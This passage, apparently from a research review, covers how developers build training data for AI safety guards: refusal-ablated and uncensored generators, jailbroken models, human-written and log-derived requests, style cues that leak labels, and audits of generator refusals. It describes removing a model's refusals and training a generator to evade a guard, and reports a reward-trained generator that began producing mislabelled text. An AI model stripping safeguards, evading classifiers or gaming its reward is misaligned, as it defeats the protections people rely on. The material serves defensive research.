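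A generator can spoil a dataset without refusing. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) used a reward to train a Dolphin version of Mistral to write requests that were hard for their guard to classify. When they read the output, they found that the generator had begun to write unsafe text when they wanted safe text, and safe text when they wanted unsafe text. The guard's F1 score on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, stayed at 0.57 after one round of this training and fell to 0.47 after two.

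### Refusal-ablated models

A safety-tuned model shows a recognisable pattern of internal activity when it is about to refuse a request. After ablation suppresses this pattern, the model refuses far less often but keeps most of its other abilities. Ablation requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can apply it only to open models.

Even after ablation, a generator could still write mildly about subjects it represents as harmful, because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Nobody has shown that this happens in this setting.

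Developers don't always explain how their generator was made. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a publicly available version of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, which they describe only as uncensored. They chose it to avoid refusals while building training data for a guard that would recognise harm in several formats.

The researchers selected 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and kept the original requests and replies. The generator then turned each case into new formats: multi-turn conversations, records of an AI agent using software tools, and records of several agents working together. This produced 3,992 single-agent records and 1,994 multi-agent records. If the plan was four single-agent and two multi-agent records per case, only 14 of 6,000 are missing, so the generator must have complied almost every time, or the researchers retried until it did.

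Subjects that often provoke refusals were not noticeably underrepresented. The unsafe single-agent records cover 14 types of failure and average 143 records per type, with 138 for agents creating malicious code and 152 for agents assisting with unsafe or illegal acts. The instructions specified the type of failure in advance, so these counts may partly reflect how the researchers assigned the types.

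The new data helped the guard with unfamiliar formats. Its average F1 score on three tests of agents' behaviour and compliance with stated policies rose by 45 points, and removing the single-agent records lowered the score on all three. On ordinary requests and replies, its average F1 score fell by only 0.35 points. The requests in the training data came from existing datasets, so the results reveal little about how well an uncensored model writes requests. They also don't show how often the ordinary version of GLM would have refused, or whether its records would have been less useful.

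### Does removing refusals restore variety?

The most detailed evidence on the quality of text from refusal-ablated models comes from work on detoxification, a related task that involves rewriting an offensive sentence in neutral language while preserving its meaning. A model learns to do this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) generated data for this task to find out whether a language model could supply the toxic sentences.

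The researchers used five ablated models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito families. Each model rewrote neutral sentences as toxic ones, with a few examples to imitate. Some of the sentences came from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences paired with neutral rewrites, and others were negative reviews from the SST-2 dataset. For each combination of model and source, the researchers trained a copy of BART, a smaller model, on the resulting pairs and tested it on human-annotated sentences from ParaDetox. For comparison, they trained another copy on ParaDetox's original pairs.

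The joint score combines measures of whether the rewritten sentence was no longer toxic, kept the original meaning and was fluent. The table also shows the score for meaning alone and the number of distinct insults in the toxic training text.

| Source text | Writer of the toxic text | Joint score | Meaning | Distinct insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 0.481 | 0.634 | 390 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.434 | 0.620 | 342 |
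| ParaDetox | Llama 3 (70B) | 0.451 | 0.634 | 293 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 (8B) | 0.428 | 0.645 | 320 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 (32B) | 0.455 | 0.623 | 367 |
| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 (8B) | 0.459 | 0.619 | 310 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.322 | 0.481 | 353 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 (70B) | 0.362 | 0.559 | 326 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 (8B) | 0.349 | 0.544 | 363 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 (32B) | 0.338 | 0.490 | 386 |
| SST-2 | Cogito v1 (8B) | 0.334 | 0.472 | 371 |

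Human text scored highest, at 0.481, and the synthetic versions scored between 0.322 and 0.459. Their scores were 5 to 11 per cent lower than the human text's when the models started from ParaDetox sentences, and 25 to 33 per cent lower when they started from reviews.

A further comparison also favoured the model trained on human text. GPT-4.1 judged pairs of outputs side by side and preferred that model in 51 to 62 per cent of cases, excluding ties, though 51 per cent is practically a draw. The paper calls this a human evaluation, but the judge was a language model.

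Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a lack of variety in the insults. The human data has the most distinct insults, and the model trained on it left 34 different ones in its output on the test set, compared with 36 to 49 for the other models. The larger Qwen3 model repeated one swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common insult in the human data appeared about 6,000 times.

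The number of distinct insults doesn't explain the scores well. Qwen3 (32B) used 386 when it rewrote reviews, nearly as many as the 390 in the human data, but the score was only 0.338. With ParaDetox sentences, it used fewer (367) and the score was 0.455. The five review-based datasets had more distinct insults on average than the five based on ParaDetox (360 compared with 326), but all of them scored lower. Llama 3 (70B) used the fewest distinct insults with both sources, but ranked third of the five generators with ParaDetox and first with reviews.

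Repetition does not explain the results any better, at least for the two generators whose most frequent insults the paper lists. The most common insult made up 41 per cent of the uses of the top five for Llama 3 (8B), 56 per cent for Qwen3 (32B) and 42 per cent in the human data. Qwen3 (32B) still scored higher than Llama 3 (8B) with both sources, although it should have produced the worse training data if repetition were the main problem.

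The source text seems to matter more. Scores for preserving meaning were close to the human result when the generators started from ParaDetox sentences, and much lower when they started from reviews. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding abuse to an already negative review often distorts its meaning. Reviews may also differ from the test sentences, which came from ParaDetox. Either explanation would account for most of the largest losses, but not for the smaller gap that remained with ParaDetox sentences. Lack of variety may have contributed to that gap, perhaps in ways that a count of insults doesn't capture, such as how people phrase an insult or what they aim it at.

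The experiment also can't show whether ablation made the writing worse, because all five generators were ablated and the researchers did not run the original versions. Those might have been just as repetitive whenever they agreed to write. The researchers also told every model to add profanity where possible, which could have contributed to the repetition because a stock swear word is the easiest way to do that.

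The study shows that text from a generator that has stopped refusing can still be worse training data than human writing. It is uncertain how far this applies to unsafe requests. Generated requests for help with harassment may also repeat the same insults, but variety in requests about fraud depends more on the schemes, victims and circumstances they describe.

### When the writer gives away the label

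An uncensored generator can cause a different problem if it writes only the unsafe requests in a dataset. For one experiment, Ilin and colleagues used safety-tuned models to generate half a million safe requests and uncensored models to generate half a million unsafe ones. Models differ in phrasing, length and punctuation, so a guard trained on this dataset can learn to detect which kind of model wrote a request instead of whether the request is unsafe.

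Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, and an uncensored model wrote 90 per cent of the unsafe ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A guard that had learned only to recognise that model's style would be right 90 per cent of the time on new requests from the same pipeline. On requests written by people, it would do no better than guessing. If the uncensored model wrote all of the unsafe requests and none of the safe ones, as in the split that Ilin and colleagues describe, the guard could score 100 per cent on the pipeline's own requests.

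Their mixed results would fit this problem. The first 100,000 synthetic requests raised AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.44 to 0.67, but the full million raised it to only 0.56. On the test set of WildGuard, another public safety dataset, AUPRC was slightly lower with synthetic data than without it at every size they tried. When the researchers kept only synthetic texts that resembled real ToxicChat examples with the same label, AUPRC on ToxicChat rose to 0.79. The discarded texts may have had a strong machine style, but they may also have had wrong labels or covered irrelevant subjects, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

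A simple check would be to have the uncensored models also write some safe requests. If the guard flagged these more often than similar safe requests from the safety-tuned models, it would probably be responding to which model wrote the request.

Benchmarks can have the same flaw. Li and colleagues also made about 4,000 multiple-choice questions that ask a model to pick out the safe or the unsafe answers. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers, and their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote the unsafe ones. A model could score well partly by grouping answers that sound alike.

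The most direct evidence concerns replies rather than requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard that checks an assistant's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. The training requests came from *HaloGuard 1.0*, and the researchers used several models to write the answers so that the guard would not learn any one model's style. Safety-tuned models wrote the refusals and cautious answers, while models with reduced safety tuning wrote the harmful ones. Using several models helps less if all those that write harmful answers share some stylistic habits.

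Of the 144,721 harmful answers, 97.8 per cent were harmful from the first word, because compliant models tend to start answering immediately. The guard could therefore do well in training by judging only the request. To test for this, the researchers gave the guard pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful. It classified both correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

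Lenin and colleagues then trained the guard on a corrective dataset of such pairs. In an early version, the safe and harmful answers in each pair came from different generators. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9 to 88 per cent, but the average F1 score on six outside benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the guard learning to tell the generators apart. The held-out pairs probably also resembled the training pairs in other ways, which would have made the test easier.

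For the final version, the researchers required the same generator to write both answers in a pair. The released guard scored 83.6 on the six benchmarks, up from 72.8 before the corrective training. The gain can't all be attributed to the same-generator rule, because the researchers also averaged the old and new models and placed the harmful part later in about half of the harmful answers. The score may also be somewhat inflated, since they designed the corrective data partly around the guard's errors on those same benchmarks.

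One remedy is to have the same model write both the safe and the unsafe requests. DuoGuard and UniGuard both did this, though possibly for other reasons. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because DuoGuard used different instructions for safe and unsafe texts, and each instruction could leave traces in the wording. If a developer uses several generators, each should produce the same ratio of safe to unsafe requests.

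The problem can return when a developer uses an uncensored model only to fill the categories that a safety-tuned model refused. If the safety-tuned model wrote the fraud requests and all the harmless ones, and the uncensored model wrote only the self-harm requests, the self-harm requests would still be identifiable by their style. The uncensored model would also need to write some of the fraud requests and some harmless requests about subjects related to self-harm, such as supporting a friend in distress.

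### Gaps that remain

Even when a generator doesn't refuse, the requests it writes depend on its instructions and seeds. Ilin and colleagues trained a guard with a million synthetic requests, but it still did poorly on OpenAI's moderation test set. They suspect that the set contains kinds of harm that their training datasets did not cover well.

*HarmAug* used a jailbroken safety-tuned model as its generator. Compared with its guard, a guard trained on a million requests from an uncensored model had a higher F1 score on WildGuard's test set (0.86 compared with 0.76) and on HarmBench (0.88 compared with 0.86), but a lower score on ToxicChat (0.55 compared with 0.67) and on OpenAI's set (0.65 compared with 0.81). The two guards differ in size and training data, so the scores can't be used to rank the generators. Still, they give developers little reason to expect an uncensored model to produce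 a better guard for every kind of request.

Developers may also leave gaps on purpose. A safety-tuned model sometimes refuses to write text that nobody should produce, such as a sexual description of a child, which may be illegal in some countries. If the generator doesn't refuse, the developer has to set those limits in the instructions and filters. A guard still needs to recognise requests for such text, so the developer has to find lawful examples elsewhere or state that the category is missing.

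### Risks and public access

A model that will write any unsafe request will usually answer one too. Someone who gains access to a developer's generator could ask it for malicious code or advice on hurting people, and the danger depends on how capable the model is. A developer can reduce this risk by running the generator on a restricted system, limiting who can send it instructions, and deleting altered copies when the project ends.

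The logs also need protection because they may contain answers as well as requests, since a compliant generator can continue past the request it was asked to write. Datasets of answers are even more dangerous. HaloGuard 2.0's English training data contains 198,003 unsafe responses, which the guard needs in order to learn to recognise harmful answers. A developer building a guard for requests can avoid storing most of these answers by keeping only the request from each output.

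Anyone can download the Dolphin models and the altered version of GLM from Hugging Face, so an attacker gains little if a developer uses an unmodified copy of one of them. The added risk is larger if the developer removes the safeguards from a stronger model and the new copy leaks.

The risk of releasing a generator is also larger if the developer trains it to evade a guard, as Deng and colleagues did. This trains the generator to write harmful requests that a safety classifier misses, which makes it useful to attackers even though the base model was public. A developer could reasonably publish the guard and keep the generator private.

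Pletenev and colleagues warn that others could misuse the method that made their generators compliant. Pham and colleagues recommend that any release of their data include clear documentation, warnings and, where necessary, access controls. These controls can limit who obtains a dataset, but they do not restrict access to the uncensored models already available to download.

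## Human-written requests and human seeds

People can write requests that a safety-tuned generator refuses to, so a developer who hires them doesn't need a jailbreak or an uncensored model. Their text may also be better for training. In the detoxification experiments of Pletenev and colleagues, human-written sentences worked better than those from any refusal-ablated model. But people are slower and more expensive than a generator, and they avoid some subjects too.

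A developer can hire people to write the whole dataset, to correct requests that a model has drafted, or to write seeds for a model to vary. The developer can also collect requests that users have sent to a chatbot.

### Writing every request

The collection by Ganguli and colleagues shows what a large group of non-specialists will write. They recruited 324 workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and gathered the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which a worker tried to make an assistant produce something harmful. Workers chose their own topics, with a short list of suggestions to start from.

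About 50 workers wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or around 600 each, so their ideas dominate the dataset. Some workers saved time by reusing a template, such as a request for an insult that targets a given group and starts with a given letter. The pay encouraged this, because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

Reviewers labelled the topics of 1,000 attacks. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct (such as lying) and bullying. So people were willing to write about hate, which most of the models in ToxiLab struggled to do. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were less common. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although their models had learned some Python. In their own informal tests, they also found successful kinds of attack that are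 missing from the dataset.

A measure to protect the workers may have contributed to these gaps. The instructions encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for disturbing material, and nobody had to write about a particular subject. If many avoided writing about self-harm for this reason, the effect on the mix of subjects would be the same as if a generator had refused to write about it. The labels can't show whether workers avoided a subject or just didn't think of it. A developer could assign subjects to fill the gaps, but the workers would then lose that protection.

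The workers' pay totaled at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to $15 or more per attack. A developer who wants only written requests would avoid some of that expense, because these workers talked to models that Anthropic had trained for the project.

Requests about weapons or medicine need writers who know the subject. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 biology prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. An assistant should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and receive consensus approval. The team then checked the coverage of themes, biological agents and prompt styles, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill the gaps.

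A generator that refuses might be unable to fill such gaps. The specialists also varied how direct, long and formal the prompts were, so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words. This addresses the weakness Karne found in guard models trained on too few styles of wording.

The number of prompts that specialists can write limits the size of human-written datasets. Members of the *BioTIER* team wrote an average of 36 prompts each. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) consists of 107 tasks by 14 experts, an average of fewer than eight each, though most of the tasks also include data files for an AI agent to analyse.

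As a rough hypothetical, if specialists earned $100 an hour, and one spent 30 minutes writing each request while three others spent ten minutes each reviewing it, each request would cost $100. A set of 542 would cost about $54,000, close to what Ganguli and colleagues paid their workers for nearly 39,000 attacks.

### Effects on writers and reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues interviewed online safety specialists before starting, warned workers about the material, and recommended regular breaks. They thought that reviewing other people's attacks might be riskier than writing them, so they gave the reviewing to a smaller group who were paid hourly and shared a chat channel. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it.

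The reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for feeling ashamed and 1.73 for feeling attentive. These averages come from 49 responses by 15 people to an optional survey, so anyone who found the work upsetting could have stopped responding. The ratings cover only reviewing, but the researchers report in general terms that the people who wrote the attacks enjoyed the task.

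In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that playing a malicious user can do harm that reading disturbing material does not, because the writer takes an active part in producing it. They cite earlier research in which people who tested AI systems reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They also describe an experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character, although they knew it wasn't real. The response was weaker but still present when they communicated with the character only by text.

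Pendse and colleagues make a reasonable case for precautions, but they draw mainly on other professions and earlier studies, so they don't establish how often such harm occurs. The contrast with Anthropic's workers may arise because those workers could avoid anything they found upsetting, whereas a writer hired to supply what a generator refused could not. Writing single requests may also be easier than holding long conversations, because the writer doesn't have to read harmful replies.

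Hiring writers only for the categories that a generator refuses would concentrate the most disturbing work on a few people. A developer could instead mix in milder subjects and let writers decline a category without losing pay. Many people who do this work are not full-time employees, so they may have no health cover through the job and would need the developer to arrange support.

### Requests from real logs

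Chat logs contain requests in users' own words, including kinds that neither a generator nor a hired writer would produce. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) used logs from schools to build *MinorBench*, a hand-written benchmark for chatbots that talk to children. The researchers, who work for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, studied 282 prompts from one science class and 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot.

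The pupils asked about sex and illegal acts, and some typed slurs. One wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Khoo and colleagues treat this question as relevant to self-harm, although it contains no word that a filter would flag. Even a generator that never refused would be unlikely to write this question when prompted for self-harm requests.

They then wrote 299 prompts, with 49 or 50 in each of six categories: danger, sexual content, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. Where possible, they adapted prompts from the logs. Six models, given a basic instruction to act as a teaching assistant for children, refused only 4 to 29 per cent of the prompts. Many of the questions would be harmless from an adult, so a safety-tuned generator might well have written them if asked. Here, people mainly contributed an understanding of what children ask.

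The small size of the set makes its results imprecise. For example, GPT-4o-mini refused 38 per cent of the 50 danger prompts when instructed to tutor 12-year-olds in mathematics, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 52 per cent. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding synthetic prompts or more real ones later. If they added synthetic prompts, a generator's refusals could affect the larger set.

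Collecting requests from logs costs little per item if the developer already runs a chatbot, but the users may never have agreed to appear in a dataset. The school logs carried no pupil identifiers, which protected the children but prevented the researchers from telling whether many pupils or only a few had written the unsafe prompts. Rewriting a prompt gives users more protection but loses some of the original wording.

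What logs contain also depends on who used the chatbot and in what setting. One teacher told the researchers that pupils asked inappropriate questions far more often when working alone than in groups. In the public chat collection used for *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, much of what classifiers flagged was hate or sexual material. Logs like these can supply many requests in some categories that generators avoid, but may contain very few about weapons.

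### Correcting a model's drafts

A developer can save human time by having models write first drafts. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* for MedHarm, a benchmark of dangerous medical requests. They considered purely human writing too expensive to scale up, but the models' raw drafts were often medically implausible, too explicit or unlike the risks of real use. They also note that safety-tuned models tend to refuse direct harmful requests, so simple prompting is a poor way to get varied and plausible cases.

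The researchers first asked several leading models for candidate requests on broad themes. Over several rounds, people with medical backgrounds removed drafts that were implausible, low-risk, duplicated, too explicit or badly framed. They rewrote the rest to make them medically sound and closer to what a doctor, student or patient might ask. Finally, the researchers labelled each request with its category, its level of risk and the safe behaviour expected of an assistant.

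The result was 1,100 requests, with 110 in each of 10 categories:

- chronic poisoning disguised as natural disease
- covert poisoning and evasion of forensic tests
- deliberate overdose
- lethal drug interactions
- drugs for euthanasia or suicide
- illegal organ harvesting
- illicit drug abuse
- chemical and biological weapons presented as medicine
- sexual assault using drugs
- harm to pregnant women or fetuses

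The researchers rated 901 of the requests as critical or high risk, so the finished set is not mild. About 40 per cent have a professional or forensic framing, and the others are direct requests or use role-play or fiction. Only qualified researchers will be able to apply for access, which makes sense because experts have made the requests more realistic.

Editing can make a vague draft specific and turn a crude one into something a person might send, which would help in categories where a generator softens its output. But the editors worked on what the models had drafted, so if every model had refused to write about a certain kind of poisoning, the editors would have had to notice the gap and write those requests themselves. The account of the pipeline does not give the number of drafts, refusals or removals per category.

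Tests with guard models raise some doubt about how subtle the edited requests are. Three open guards blocked 1,044 to 1,085 of the 1,100 requests, while OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 506. Karne found that guards miss many more requests when the wording is indirect, though that experiment allowed them fewer false alarms. The three open guards also blocked 38 to 74 of 1,000 harmless questions from medical licensing exams, so they may have been reacting partly to dangerous medical vocabulary, which the editors could not remove from the requests without changing the subject.

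### Inferring requests from harmful text

*SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) starts from harmful text written by people and works backwards to a request. Shi and colleagues reversed the request-reply pairs in real ChatGPT conversations and trained a small LLaMA model on them, so that it learned $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of a request $x$ given a reply $y$, instead of the usual $P(y \mid x)$. Given a hateful post, the model writes a request that could have produced it.

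The generator no longer has to invent something harmful, because the harm is already in its input. It only has to guess the question from the answer. A more basic reason to expect few refusals is that LLaMA was a base model, and its target output in the reversed training data was always a user's message. Any refusals by ChatGPT in those conversations appeared only as input.

The source texts were hateful comments, posts about suicide and depression, erotic stories, and tips on illegal or unethical behaviour. GPT-4 then judged whether each inferred request was unsafe to answer, and Shi and colleagues kept only those it judged unsafe.

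| Category | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5,004 | 3,274 | 65% |
| Sexual content | 4,411 | 2,149 | 49% |
| Illegal activities | 4,198 | 2,384 | 57% |
| Self-harm | 8,604 | 2,447 | 28% |

The low figure for self-harm probably has little to do with refusals. Many of the posts came from forums where people describe depression, and the request behind such a post may be harmless. The filter may also have been too narrow, since a message from someone in distress can need careful handling even when it is safe to answer.

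GPT-4 rated 60 per cent of its own replies to a held-out sample of the surviving requests as safe, compared with 99 per cent of its replies to prompts from an earlier Anthropic dataset. Claude 3 gave similar ratings (50 and 99 per cent). Some of the gap may reflect disagreement over what is harmful, particularly for sexual content, but the method evidently found many requests that GPT-4's safety training handled badly.

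Refusals can return if a developer uses a safety-tuned model to infer the requests. Chu and colleagues found that such models often, but not always, process harmful text when the purpose is harmless. Source text can also be missing before any model is used. Reddit removes most illegal content quickly, so Shi and colleagues relied on two forums where some of it remained. For weapons, a developer would have to collect dangerous instructions as source text, and that collection would itself be a hazard.

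*Safety Pretraining* (2025) applies a related method to a large collection of web text, turning passages with high harm scores into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses. This draws on a wider range of sources than four chosen categories, but it still can't supply requests about harms people rarely discuss openly on the web.

### Whether human seeds remove the bias

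Seeds let developers produce more requests from a small amount of human writing, and they ensure that no category with seeds ends up empty, but refusals can still change the planned mix. Suppose people write 100 seeds in each of two categories and the developer asks for ten variants of each seed. If the generator refuses 5 per cent of the time in the first category and 80 per cent in the second, the developer will have 1,050 requests in the first and 300 in the second, counting the seeds, so the second category will make up 22 per cent of the dataset instead of half. If the generator mostly refuses to vary the most serious seeds, the variants will also be skewed towards the milder ones.

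How often generators refuse depends on the model and the task. In Karne's experiment, the Claude models reworded nearly all the requests they received, but most of their few refusals concerned biology, where experts are scarce. Lee and colleagues found that Gemma usually refused to write new requests without a jailbreak, even when they gave it existing requests as examples.

A script that fills in templates avoids refusals because no model is involved. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark covering six scientific fields, combined templates from an older dataset with new ones based on real incidents, developed with help from experts. It then inserted the names of particular hazards to produce a large initial set for further development. Requests made this way can differ by little more than one term, so their number can exaggerate their variety.

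*BioDisclose* (2026) treats prompts from the same scenario as related, not as independent examples of misuse. Its 480 prompts come from 24 biomedical scenarios, each in 20 versions. A developer who generates many requests from each seed could likewise report the number of seeds alongside the number of requests.

Datasets generated from seeds also tend to lack what the seeds' writers left out. A generator that varied the attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues would have no example of a request for harmful code to work from. The writers' instructions can cause such gaps. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 projects that tested AI systems for harmful behaviour, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from open invitations to make a model misbehave to requests to test for a single named risk, and the researchers argue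 that instructions limit which harms a project can find.

They also rewrote five real sets of instructions for human testers into 45 versions and gave them to a model, which made 22,500 attacks. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, and fewer when they included definitions of harm. This is only indirect evidence about seeds, because the attacker was a model and the experiment measured success, not the range of subjects.

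Human seeds make refusals easier to interpret. If a generator refuses to vary a seed, the developer can tell from the seed what kind of request is missing. Specialists could then spend their limited time writing variants of the refused seeds and leave the rest to the generator.

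## Measuring, correcting and declaring the gap

A developer can pass refused seeds to specialists only if the refusals are on record. Few of the projects described so far published such a record, although it is cheap to keep. An audit that produces one has six steps:

1. Log every attempt, including those that a provider's filter blocks.
2. Sort the outputs into usable requests, hard refusals, softened requests and other failures.
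3. Calculate the yield of each category and subcategory, with an interval for its uncertainty.
4. Have people read a sample of the outputs.
5. Compare the usable requests with requests from an independent source.
6. Publish the results in a table.

### Logging attempts

Each log entry needs the category and subcategory, the instruction, the model's exact version, the date, the sampling settings and the output or error message.

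Sampling settings can change whether a model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on prompts that each model had refused when it always picked the most likely next word. They tried each prompt ten times at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of the prompts produced at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. A yield of zero at one setting therefore doesn't prove that the generator always refuses.

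Blocks need their own column because their share of refusals can differ greatly between providers. In *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that most of GPT-5's refusals in text tasks came from the model itself, while most of Gemini 2.5's came from blocks.

A log of refusals would preserve information that the finished benchmark lacks. Lee and colleagues used a Gemini model to draw the input pictures. It sometimes refused to draw even harmless ones, and they discarded those cases. If refusals left no pictures for a harmful theme, they replaced the theme with the next candidate on their list, until each subcategory had 20 themes. Each finished subcategory has between 54 and 60 image scenarios, and these similar counts don't show which themes were replacements.

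### Detecting refusals

UniSAFE identified refusals by the models it tested by searching the first 20 characters of each reply for 12 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". A manual check confirmed that the list covered every refusal in the results. The same search would work poorly on a generator's log, because a softened request contains no refusal phrase. It could also miss open refusals. One refusal by Claude Opus 4.6 in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* begins "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the 12 phrases.

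Even punctuation can make a phrase list fail. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 used curly apostrophes, which the study's search patterns did not recognise. Converting them to straight apostrophes fixed the problem, which had affected 134 records.

Several projects have compared automatic labels with human ones. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, used replies from 32 models to requests for toxin designs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested a set of search patterns on replies from its study of how models treat cybersecurity defenders. The table gives the share of replies on which each method agreed with people.

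| Source | Replies checked | Phrase search | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 200 | 77.5% | 94.0% (GPT-4o), 90.0% (SORRY-Bench judge) |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | XSTest replies | 90.0% | 96.3% (WildGuard) |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 200 | 80.0% | – |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 | – | 95.0% (GPT-5.5) |

Model judges did better than phrase searches wherever researchers tried both. The WildGuard figure probably overstates its performance, because it covers only replies on which the human annotators agreed with one another. The GPT-5.5 figure is based on only 100 replies, so its 95 per cent interval is about 89 to 98 per cent.

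Phrase searches can undercount or overcount refusals. In the toxin study, searching whole replies for 31 phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals, most of which were worded indirectly. The pattern search in *Defensive Refusal Bias* counted more refusals than the annotators did. Its patterns included ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, which can also appear in replies that comply.

A developer who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. Let $o$ be the share of outputs that the detector flags, $s$ the share of real refusals that it catches and $f$ the share of other outputs that it flags by mistake. The estimated refusal rate is

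$$\hat r=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

In the toxin study, the phrase list caught 56.4 per cent of refusals and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the other replies. If a list with those error rates flagged 30 per cent of a generator's outputs, the true refusal rate would be about 50 per cent. The error rates for a generator's outputs may be quite different, so the developer needs to measure them on a hand-labelled sample from the log.

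Judges also need a written definition of refusal, because the definition can change the label on many outputs. The judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) does not count a reply as a refusal if it declines the core request but gives alternatives or general guidance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* counts such replies as non-compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats an empty deflection as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. The disclaimer rule suits a generator audit. The deflection rule would merge softened requests with hard refusals, so an audit needs a separate label for softened requests.

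The closest case to a generator's work is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), in which models edited human texts, some of them hateful, and sometimes refused. The researchers found that a model judge detected refusals better than keywords did. They asked the judge twice about each output and recorded a refusal if either answer was yes. This should catch more refusals than asking once, but also discard more valid edits.

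None of these comparisons tests how well a judge recognises softened requests. To recognise them, the judge would have to see the developer's instruction as well as the output, and decide whether the request has the intent, detail and realism that the instruction specified. The judge may also leave some outputs unlabelled. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge refused to classify 0.5 per cent of replies, and these are likely to be among the most sensitive.

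### Calculating yields

Suppose that a generator makes 200 attempts at self-harm requests and 7 of them are usable. The yield is 3.5 per cent, but another 200 attempts could easily produce 4 or 11. A Wilson interval gives the range of true yields that fit the result reasonably well. For $k$ usable requests from $n$ attempts, with $\hat p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

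$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 out of 200, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 7.0 per cent. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is a poor choice for low yields. It would have zero width if no request were usable, wrongly implying certainty that the generator never complies.

Finding no usable requests in 200 attempts leaves considerable doubt about the true yield. If the true yield is $y$, the chance of this result is $(1-y)^{200}$, which stays above 5 per cent until $y$ reaches about 1.5 per cent. At that yield, 10,000 attempts would produce about 150 usable requests. Showing that the yield is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

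The published table could look like this one, which uses invented figures.

| Category | Attempts | Blocked | Hard refusal | Softened | Other failure | Usable | Yield (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 172 | 86.0% (80.5–90.1%) |
| Self-harm | 200 | 31 | 118 | 39 | 5 | 7 | 3.5% (1.7–7.0%) |
| Biological weapons | 200 | 64 | 131 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0% (0–1.9%) |

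The upper limit in the last row is 1.9 per cent instead of 1.5 because a Wilson interval is two-sided. In the self-harm row, a phrase search would count the 39 softened requests as usable, giving a yield of 23 per cent.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the developer asks for five requests at a time, as Padhi and colleagues did, one refusal loses all five. A log of 200 requested items then contains only 40 independent attempts. If none of the 40 produces a usable request, the result is compatible with a true yield of up to about 7 per cent.

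With many fine categories, some estimates will be misleading by chance. If HaloGuard's developers calculated a 95 per cent interval for the yield in each of its 2,416 harmful subcategories, about 120 of the intervals would exclude the true yield. An odd result in a single subcategory is therefore a reason to make more attempts there before drawing conclusions.

### Reading a sample and checking another source

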